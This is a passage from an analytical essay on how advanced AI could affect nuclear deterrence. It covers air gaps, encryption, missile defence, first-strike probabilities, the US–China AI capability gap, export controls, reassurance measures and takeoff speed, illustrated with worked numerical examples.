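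In a chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon recommends countering these threats with stricter use of air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. Air gaps do sometimes fail. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is widely thought to have crossed one on a USB drive. But an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would have to cross air gaps at many sites on the same day.

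Air gaps cannot protect orders that travel by radio to submarines and trucks. Fearon suggests protecting these orders with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that senders and receivers share in advance. He admits he is guessing, but he would be surprised if no clever method could make these links impenetrable.

A recent result makes the encryption half of this answer less reassuring. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK, designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits,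 for example, cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack, which two years of expert review had missed.

The discovery suggests that a cryptographic method can pass two years of expert review and still have a flaw that AI can help find. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did not expose any working network, nuclear or otherwise. HAWK was also a new design, and older methods have survived far more scrutiny. Military ciphers may still be at particular risk if their secrecy means fewer experts have tried to break them.

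Fearon's printed codes are a stronger defence. If they are truly random and operators use each one only once, there is no pattern for a computer to find, however intelligent it is. To read or forge an order, an attacker would have to steal the code tables or recruit someone with access to them. An attacker could still block the order by jamming the radio signal, which neither encryption nor codes can prevent. To guard against that, the defender needs several independent ways of sending the order, or instructions that submarine crews already have on board.

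### Missile defence

A missile defence would be most useful to an attacker after a first strike had left the victim with only a few missiles. AI could predict where those missiles were going, help tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. The attacker would still need the interceptors, and the United States has only 44 ground-based ones.

Pimpale gives each American interceptor a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Suppose five missiles with one warhead each survive a first strike, and the United States fires eight interceptors at each warhead. If the outcomes are independent, the United States has a 99 per cent chance of stopping all five. If each missile also releases one decoy that the defence cannot tell from a warhead, there are four interceptors for each object, and the chance falls to 81 per cent. With three decoys per missile,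 it is 32 per cent. AI that could reliably recognise decoys would bring the chance back to 99 per cent.

To learn this, however, the software would need good data on what real decoys look like to radar and heat sensors. Winter-Levy points out that rivals have strong reason to hide that data, and could release misleading decoys during missile tests that they know the United States is watching. Rivals could also use missiles that change course unpredictably.

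Even a perfect defence against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing an underwater drone, Poseidon, for this kind of purpose. Such weapons might restore deterrence, but bombs hidden in a rival's cities would bring new risks of theft, accident and discovery.

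### Making everything work on the same day

Fearon uses the term AGI broadly enough to include superintelligence. He thinks the debate becomes pointless if people can assume AI has any power they like. An AI able to brainwash generals could defeat every safeguard, but it would also create bigger problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence. Fearon therefore looks for limits that should apply to any intelligence. AI cannot break the laws of physics. It lacks the information to predict a choice that a commander makes by tossing a coin in private. It also cannot predict with certainty the outcome of an operation with thousands of steps that nobody has ever carried out.

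A disarming strike against a large arsenal will probably leave at least one launcher intact unless the attacker is almost certain to destroy each one. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of destroying them all is only 0.6 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent. With 99.9 per cent, it is 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one launcher survives. But that last improvement of less than one percentage point more than doubles the attacker's chance of complete success, so a defender has good reason to worry about a rival that is already nearly able to disarm it.

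The attacker would find it very hard to show that its success rate was 99.9 per cent. By a standard statistical rule, it would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row to be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts. It can practise on its own trucks and submarines, but not on an enemy's real forces while the enemy tries to hide them. Simulations don't solve this problem, because the attacker has to build them on guesses about what the enemy would do.

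Assuming that each launcher's fate is independent of the others can make an attack look harder than it is. If a system works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and fails completely the other 5 per cent, leaving all 100 launchers intact, each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 100 is also 95 per cent. Real failures would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, one type of decoy might fool the software everywhere, and firing more missiles at the wrong places would not help.

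Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against well-organised nuclear forces. If he is right, winning the AI race would bring much less power over nuclear-armed rivals than some people expect. Winter-Levy estimates that the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still cannot make North Korea do things it strongly opposes. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

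### Could the calculation itself be impossible?

Edward Geist, who led the 2018 RAND report, makes a more technical argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*. He uses theoretical computer science to argue that more data and faster computers cannot reliably clear away the fog of war. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) distinguishes two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. To decide which data to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of how the enemy deceives, and it cannot safely get that theory from the same data.

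The calculation may also take too long. If sensors detect 20 objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations. With 40 objects, there are about a trillion. More data can rule some of these out, but the computer also has to check each new piece of data against all the rest. Clever programs do not have to examine every combination, but Geist argues that when combining sensor data on the scale of a disarming strike, the time needed may still grow faster than any realistic supply of computing power.

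Lin admires the argument but notes two ways around it. The argument applies to the worst possible cases, and a real battlefield might be much easier. But the defender will try to make the problem as hard as it can, for instance by adding decoys, so an attacker planning a first strike cannot count on an average case. The attacker might also accept an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing but may not be good enough. If the best possible answer would locate all 100 launchers, one guaranteed only to be within a factor of two of the best might locate just 50.

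Still, a defender would be unwise to rely on mathematics alone. Nobody has proved that hiding missiles always creates one of the hardest cases, and programs often do much better in practice than the theory guarantees. AI may also find faster methods than those Geist had in mind. Winter-Levy takes the argument seriously but does not go as far as Geist. The point about deception is more secure than the mathematical one, because computing cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

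AI could also improve the deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's idea that AI might act as a "fog of war machine" and make forces harder to find. Lin adds that the defender starts with an advantage because it knows its own launchers and can test many tricks on them in private. The attacker has to plan without knowing which tricks it will meet.

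### An imperfect strike could still matter

Not every strategist accepts the very high standard that these arguments set for the attacker. Academic theories of mutual assured destruction mostly hold that a strike which destroys 90 per cent of a large arsenal is still useless, because the remaining 10 per cent would be devastating. American policy has long given more weight to damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. On that view, AI does not have to find every missile to be worth having, because a leader who believes war is coming anyway may prefer to face five missiles instead of 300.

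Schelling's condition for striking first shows how this could affect a crisis. In the earlier example, a state without a shield should attack only if it thought the chance of its rival attacking was above one third. If better tracking halved the damage it would suffer after striking first, from 20 to 10, the threshold would fall to one fifth. The state would then attack at a lower perceived risk, even though it would still expect retaliation.

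Fearon accepts part of this. He thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, but sees more danger in a crisis, when each side fears the other will strike first. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the target's forces stay as they are today. He proposes making those forces more secure and believes this is possible, but states may not be able to do it in time.

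### Can countermeasures keep up?

Pimpale argues that AI could make countermeasures unaffordable for a country that falls behind. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the threatened state can defeat its rival's missile shield by building more missiles. But if AI allowed the rival to make interceptors for $100,000, each extra missile would cost more to build than to stop. Pimpale estimates that a country could become able to disarm its rivals two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

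The evidence for such a large fall in costs is fairly thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration, much of which AI might automate, make up roughly half to two thirds of their spending. If AI did all of this work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's level. To cut total costs tenfold, the companies would also have to cut production costs by about two thirds to four fifths. Even then, the $10 million interceptor would only match the $1 million missile in cost.

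Pimpale replies that components would get cheaper too. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price also covers research and testing. That is fair, but it would have to be true of most of what goes into a rocket. Some countermeasures would also remain very cheap. A country does not need advanced AI to put netting over a road, and Pimpale agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

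Time may be a bigger problem than money. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts more slowly, its forces are vulnerable until it catches up. Soviet submarines were vulnerable in this way during parts of the 1960s to 1980s, when the Soviet navy was slow to respond to American tracking. The United States could never completely disarm the Soviet Union, but it could follow Soviet submarines much better than most people realised.

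A rival would probably notice new satellites, interceptors or undersea sensors in time to respond, but it might not notice software that got far more out of data the United States already collects. The US armed forces would still have to test the software, train people to use it and persuade political leaders to trust it, which would probably take longer than writing it. But the rival could not see how far that work had gone either.

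### Untestable weapons deter their owners more than they reassure their rivals

Lalwani asks what would happen if officials told the president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have good reason to doubt them, because the system could not have been tested in a real attack and a mistake could destroy American cities. To act on the claim, the president would have to order hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear launches. The United States did not launch such an attack even in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

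Doubt about whether the system would work can discourage the president from attacking without reassuring China. Suppose both governments think there is a 30 per cent chance that the system could destroy all of China's weapons. An attack would then carry a 70 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, which is a strong reason not to order one. But Chinese planners would also see a 30 per cent chance that their country has already lost its deterrent, so they would have good reason to build more missiles or prepare to launch sooner, even though they think the system would probably fail.

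Chinese planners could expect Washington to hold back if they knew that it also put the chance at 30 per cent. But they cannot see Washington's estimate, and a programme's managers may have persuaded the president that the chance is 95 per cent. The planners also have to consider that in a crisis, American leaders who expect war might decide that an imperfect first strike is better than waiting.

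Weisiger argues that military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about what it can do. This seems too optimistic. In the example, an accurate estimate of 30 per cent is enough to give China a reason to change its nuclear posture. Exaggeration would make the problem worse.

In a 2025 analysis published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Goldstein and Salib expect countries to take serious risks to preserve their ability to retaliate if AGI threatens it. Winter-Levy gives some examples. Launchers that drive faster are harder to hit but have more accidents. Sending fewer radio messages makes forces harder to find but harder to control. Leaders who fear that an enemy could block their orders may also let junior commanders decide when to launch.

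Decoys, tunnels and extra communication links are safer than giving junior commanders launch authority, but a government has to pay for them before it knows whether the threat is real. A leader can delegate launch authority in a day, while a new communications network may take years to build, so a government that prepares late may have only the more dangerous choices left. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons on the way to AGI, however AGI develops. Lalwani recommends checking nuclear systems now for flaws that advanced AI could exploit.

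## How unequal capability changes the danger

If two rivals simultaneously gained an equal ability to disarm each other, neither would have a preventive motive to attack, because the odds of winning a war would not change. They would still be less safe because, by Schelling's reasoning, each would suffer less by striking first, so a smaller scare could start a war.

When only one side gains the capability, its rival also expects to lose power. The more one-sided the gain, the larger the loss, and a large loss can justify drastic action even if the rival thinks that loss is fairly unlikely.

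### A small arsenal has less to spare

Suppose a first strike destroys 95 per cent of a country's warheads, and the attacker has a shield that can stop 20. If the country began with 3,000 warheads, 150 survive and 130 get through. If it began with 300, 15 survive and none gets through. The attacker is equally good at destroying warheads in both cases, but the country loses its ability to retaliate only in the second.

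The smaller country could double its arsenal to 600, so that 30 warheads survive and ten get through. It would get the same result by keeping 300 and hiding them well enough that 10 per cent survive instead of 5. Ten warheads could destroy much of ten cities, so a modest improvement might restore deterrence. But if the attacker then expanded its shield to stop 30 warheads, none of the smaller country's would get through, while the larger country would still get 120 through.

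A government might build a shield that stops 20 warheads to protect itself from a minor power that has only 20. A rival with 300 would have good reason to object, because the same shield could stop whatever survived a first strike. Tracking systems raise the same problem, which is why Russia and China worry about American efforts to find a minor power's mobile missiles. Satellites in low orbit pass over most of the world, and software that recognises North Korean launchers may need little more than new pictures to recognise Chinese ones. Finding every launcher in a country as large as China would be much harder, but success against North Korea would show Chinese planners that the method can work. If China responds to the United States by building more missiles, India may build more because of China, and Pakistan because of India.

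### Why the weaker side takes bigger risks

The weaker side's quickest remedy is to plan to fire sooner. If the country with 300 warheads launched 100 of them before the enemy's warheads arrived, at least 80 would get through the shield, but none would if it waited. The country with 3,000 would get 130 through even after waiting, so it can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

A government that doubts its leaders would survive an attack and decide in time how to respond might let field commanders decide whether to fire, or let software detect an attack and pass on the order to fire. Either choice would raise the risk of accidental war.

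In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects states that are confident in their second strike to avoid AI that is fast but unreliable, and insecure states to find it more tempting. He suggests North Korea, Pakistan and Russia as examples of states that might be tempted. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, whereas the United States decided against an uncrewed version of its new B-21 bomber. AI may also speed up conventional war so much that a weaker state fears losing before its leaders can decide whether to use nuclear weapons, giving it another reason to launch on warning or delegate authority.

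Early-warning software would have to learn from simulations, because there are no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on. People may also trust it too much. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments that were always right. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the machine was wrong, but an officer used to trusting better software might have believed it.

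Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. Russia's behaviour could also have a different cause. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and may want automation so that nobody can refuse an order to fire. Britain and France fit his argument better. Both have small arsenals, but they rely on hard-to-find submarines, and both have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. China has made a similar promise although its forces are less secure. This counts somewhat against his argument, unless the promise means little.

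Automation could also help a weak state without increasing the danger. An uncrewed submarine that stayed at sea for months might give a country with few launchers a more reliable second strike, and software that spotted missiles sooner would give leaders more time to think. But Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. An insecure state is likely to deploy such a system earlier because it has more to fear from waiting.

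### The argument that an AI gap endangers deterrence

The disarming strike that Pimpale fears would require the attacker to do six things at once: stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, shoot down whatever survived, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale's central premise is that these tasks have been too expensive, not physically impossible. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading country could afford to attempt them all, while its rival would still pay as much as before for each new missile.

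The argument therefore holds only if AI cuts costs dramatically and the rival doesn't get similar savings soon afterwards. The evidence for the savings is thin, as the accounts of the rocket companies showed, and the assumption about the rival is doubtful if the gap is short. Suppose the leader's AI makes interceptors a hundred times cheaper and the rival is nine months behind. Nine months later, the rival could use equally good AI to design cheaper missiles and decoys, probably before the leader had built, tested and launched tens of thousands of interceptors. The leader needs a lead of several years, a lead that keeps growing, or enough extra chips to run many more copies of an equally good AI than its rival can.

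Needing all six conditions also makes success less likely. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 53 per cent. The true chance could be higher, because a large AI lead would probably help meet several conditions at once, but AI would do less to overcome leaders' reluctance. Pimpale suggests that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That might weaken the moral objection to a first strike, but not the fear of retaliation.

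Pimpale sees three options for the country that is behind. It can enlarge its arsenal, try to narrow the gap by disrupting supplies or sabotaging AI training, or seek a treaty. He doubts that the leading country would agree to limits that mostly help its rival. This seems too pessimistic, because the leading country would also benefit if its rival stopped preparing to launch on warning and gave up sabotage. The ABM Treaty rested on a similar shared interest.

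### A very large lead may be safer than a middling one

Pimpale also points out that sabotage works only early, because destroying a data centre may achieve little once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI. A state that is far behind therefore has the strongest motive to attack but may have no attack that would work.

The bargaining example shows how this could make a medium-sized capability gap the most dangerous. In that example, the declining state lost 0.5 by going to war, and 0.9 over time for each 0.1 of power it lost. Suppose the loss of power is certain unless an attack prevents it, and an attack becomes less likely to work as the rival's lead grows.

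| Rival's lead | Power lost per period | Total cost of that loss | Chance that an attack works | Average saving from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.45 | 80% | 0.36 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 2.70 | 60% | 1.62 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 4.50 | 10% | 0.45 |

Attacking is worthwhile only against the middling lead, where the saving is greater than 0.5. The chances of success are assumptions, and an attack on the very large lead would also be worthwhile if it had a 20 per cent chance of working. But the pattern is plausible. A country that aims for an overwhelming lead has to pass through the middling stage first, and its rival can see where it is heading and may decide to act while the gap is still opening.

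A very large lead would not remove the other dangers. A state that can no longer stop its rival's AI programme may still have nuclear weapons for years, and it would have a strong reason to keep them ready to fire.

The leader may also be tempted to attack if its rival is catching up. Burdette and Demelash think this case is more likely to lead to war. In one version of the model Patell and Guest use, an aggressive leader is so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight immediately than leave a decisive advantage unused.

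American politics suggests that a country may feel insecure even when it is clearly ahead. When Zilan Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could safely slow AI development, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans treat China's resources as though they were AI capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Americans also worry about Chinese talent returning home, yet 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. This anxiety has mostly led to demands for export controls and faster development, which are much less drastic than war.

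### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

The best American models are ahead, but estimates of the gap vary widely. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 per cent less. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily had put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

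Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. If both models score above 90 per cent on an easy test, the gap between them must be less than 10 points. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method, which lowered the Chinese models' scores slightly. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the current index in early December, which is hard to reconcile with the 18 points in Tom's Hardware.

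Estimates in months also vary. Tom's Hardware reports that the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between a leading Chinese model, GLM 5.3, and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. EconoTimes cites another index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American model. If the American model was not the best available, China was more than 93 days behind the frontier.

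Sources also disagree on whether the gap is growing. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, judged that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index then showed a fairly constant gap. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute thought the gap was shrinking. The institute put China's best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, estimated that the performance gap fell to 6 per cent in June from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low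 6%* (2026).

Comparisons of AI capability depend heavily on when they are made. The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September.

Overall scores can also hide the skills that matter most to nuclear planners. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how CAISI and the British institute tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, partly by seeing whether it could turn a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A Chinese official worried about command networks would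 find this more alarming than a 3 per cent gap in general performance. But both governments that ran the test have an interest in the result, and Moonshot has since released a newer model.

The gap in chips is larger and easier to see. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Nvidia chip can do 50 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second when running AI models, 25 times as many as the Huawei chip. It also has twice as much memory and moves data in and out of that memory about five times as fast. China could close some of the gap by linking more chips together, if it could make enough of them.

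Chinese companies had partly avoided American export controls by renting computing power in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that will provide more computing power than a set limit, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

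Companies cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.

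It is too early to know how much the rule will slow Chinese AI, but it may make China's leaders more worried about the future even if it works as intended. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) calls the chips "super intelligence" technology in its announcement (BIS, 2026). Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to keep superintelligence for itself.

None of these measures covers military use. Horowitz writes that leadership in technology is "less than half the battle", because armed forces also have to work out how to fight with it. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready when the American Civil War began, but the Union's leading generals distrusted them and kept to the older muzzle-loaders. A six-month lead in AI models could likewise bring no military advantage if the other side's armed forces adopted AI a year sooner. Patell and Guest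 note that the Pentagon has given contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that Chinese military researchers treated even Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power. This is evidence of American interest and Chinese concern, but it is little help in judging which side is ahead in military use.

The disagreement could leave both governments believing that they are losing. An American official could conclude from the record-low 3 per cent gap that the lead is about to disappear, while a Chinese official could conclude from the cyberattack tests and the chip rule that China is falling further behind. Both governments would then have a preventive motive at the same time, which could not happen if they agreed on where power was shifting.

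### Can the stronger state reassure the weaker one?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise faces the commitment problem, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. A sincere government might also change its mind or lose an election.

In the model, a promise holds back an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the value of domination. If domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 20, the state still gains 80 by breaking the promise. Giving up 20 in advance to look peaceful works no better, because an aggressive state would also give up 20 for the chance to gain 100 later. Damage to the country's reputation may be a weak penalty too, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a dominant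 country would need less foreign goodwill.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many measures. The United States could hold regular talks, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and require the president to consult Congress before any first strike, including a covert one. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. It could also give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes, although announcing new rules for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

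Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would make promises physically harder to break. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, or systems that shut down important American assets if the United States strikes first. All of these would be hard to verify and vulnerable to trickery. An enemy might fake the signal for an American first strike, and the United States might secretly build ordinary weapons alongside the restricted ones. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. The November chip rule does the opposite by extending American control over chips abroad.

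They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival. Such a rival may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries' independence. The United States only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which war looks worthwhile, which does not require removing all of the uncertainty.

In the bargaining example, that level was about 11 per cent for a state that expected to lose everything. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if it is, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China. Multiplying these gives a 20 per cent chance of domination, enough to justify war. If American promises and safeguards halved the last estimate to 40 per cent, the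 chance of domination would fall to 10 per cent, just below the threshold. But if China's leaders were sure that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the same safeguards would leave that chance at 40 per cent. The United States would have to convince them that the chance of its using the advantage against China was below about 11 per cent, which is much harder.

A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. If China is six to nine months behind and keeps pace, even temporary safeguards might be enough. If the American lead starts to grow quickly, the safeguards would have to last much longer, and China would have less reason to trust them.

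Reassurance could also make the weaker side's nuclear forces less dangerous. Horowitz suggests one agreement to keep people in charge of every launch decision, and another to share information about accidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. He expects the least secure states to be the least willing to give up automatic retaliation. They would be easier to persuade if they were more confident their forces could survive an attack, so the stronger state may have to tolerate, or even welcome, some of the weaker state's efforts to protect its missiles.

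## Fast and slow development: how predictable is the danger?

Debates about the pace of AI often confuse how great the danger of war is, how long it lasts and how well anyone can foresee it. If slow development brought a 2 per cent risk of war each year for ten years, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. If fast development brought an 8 per cent risk each year for two years, the total would be about 15 per cent. The fast path would be four times as dangerous in any given year but slightly safer overall. Its risk might also be much harder to estimate. If the yearly risk could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 28 per cent.

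AI researchers use the term takeoff speed for how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. This is separate from how soon AI reaches human ability. The world could wait thirty years for AGI and then get superintelligence within months, or it could get AGI in 2028 and see only gradual improvement afterwards.

The experts at RAND's 2017 workshops discussed several paths AI might take by 2040. Progress might plateau once current techniques matured, or continue in small steps as computers got faster and cheaper. Geist and Lohn also describe a "limited breakout", in which a program able to rewrite itself would quickly become as capable as its hardware allowed but remain worse than people at some tasks. The most extreme possibility was superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought might emerge within hours or minutes once AI could improve itself.

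Geist and Lohn mostly set aside the two extremes of AI progress, expecting a stall to change little and superintelligence to make nuclear strategy irrelevant by either saving or destroying humanity. They also treated small steps and a limited breakout as nearly the same, because both would produce powerful but fallible AI by 2040. This approach is reasonable for predicting which weapons will exist in 2040, but not for predicting what rivals will do before then, because a government that expects superintelligence next year could still use its nuclear weapons before it arrives.

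### The same loss of power at two speeds

In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, war reduces its payoff by 0.1 a year, and it values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year. It attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.056 in the next year. Suppose now that its chance is certain to fall by 0.4 in total, to 0.2.

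If the fall takes ten years, at 0.04 a year, the declining state never has a reason to attack. War is worth 0.5 a year to it, and a permanent loss of 0.04 a year starting next year is equivalent to losing 0.36 today, so it will accept peace if it gets 0.86 of the disputed good this year. If the fall takes only four years, at 0.1 a year, it needs 1.4 this year. The rising state has only 1 to give, so the declining state attacks at once.

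The threshold rises as the declining state weakens, because fighting becomes less attractive to it while the rising state can still offer the whole good for a year of peace. By the last year of the slow path, the declining state's chance of winning is 0.24 and the threshold is about 0.096. A steady pace that is safe in the first year therefore stays safe.

When the pace accelerates, war may come only after a delay. If the yearly loss doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 and then to 0.08, the state waits for two years and attacks in the third, when the loss exceeds that year's threshold of 0.062. AI development could follow this pattern if AI speeds up AI research. Krainin (2015) modelled long-term shifts in power and also found that a shift may cause war only after a delay, and that relatively slow shifts can cause war if they persist.

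The safety of the slow path depends heavily on how patient the state is. If it valued next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's, the threshold would fall to about 0.026, and even a loss of 0.04 a year would lead to war. The damage from a nuclear war would raise the threshold and might remove the motive to attack on either path.

The calculation also assumes that the two sides can agree on a new division every year and that the rising state is willing to make very large concessions. If its voters would accept giving up no more than 0.8 of the good in the first year, the slow path would also lead to war.

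Finally, the declining state has to know which path it is on. If it can't tell, it will attack once it thinks the chance of the fast path is above about 26 per cent, so it might start a war over rapid progress that was not happening.

### Slow development leaves time to respond

A rival that faces slow development can watch new systems in exercises, learn which ones work and protect its forces against those. If decoys and spare communication links took two years to build and then stopped any further loss, the declining state would lose 0.08 on the slow path and 0.2 on the fast one. On the fast path it would not wait for the countermeasures, because the first year's loss of 0.1 is already above the threshold.

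Slow development is more likely to lead to an arms race than to a sudden attack. Arms races are fairly easy to recognise because missiles, submarines and satellites take years to build, legislatures debate their funding, and foreign analysts can count many of them. Governments also have time to negotiate, as the Soviet Union did while it worked out how to defeat Reagan's missile shield.

But the danger lasts longer when development is slow. A state that keeps its missiles ready to fire on warning might run a 0.5 per cent risk of accidental war each year. Over two years, that adds up to about 1 per cent, and over ten years to nearly 5 per cent. A crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, would also have more time to break out while both sides are nervous about their forces.

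An essay on the forum GreaterWrong, *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, gives a more hopeful reason to expect peace on a slow path. It draws on the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1958 that races to build more weapons lead to war more often than races to build better ones. In a race for quality, a new invention can change who is ahead, so neither side can count on a lasting lead. The essay predicts that competition in AI will be mainly a race for quality.

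This now looks doubtful. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at an influential AI forecast, AI has improved since 2020 largely because of more computing power and giant data centres. If so, countries are competing over quantity too, and a country with more chips might build a lasting lead. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* also accepts that slow development has its own dangers. If states cannot detect AI hidden in their networks, they cannot enforce a promise not to attack, and they might harass each other constantly in ways too small to notice.

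### Fast development hides the trigger and the date

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt considers what would happen if AI automated scientific research, including military research. He writes that, without studying the details, one might guess this is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Even that would be alarming, because the average risk would be about five times today's.

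Cotton-Barratt thinks faster change would probably give each state more private information about what it can do. A state with a powerful new weapon might be unable to prove it has one without letting rivals study the weapon and respond, so bargaining could fail. A state might also go to war because it wrongly believed its rival's research was about to produce an unbeatable lead.

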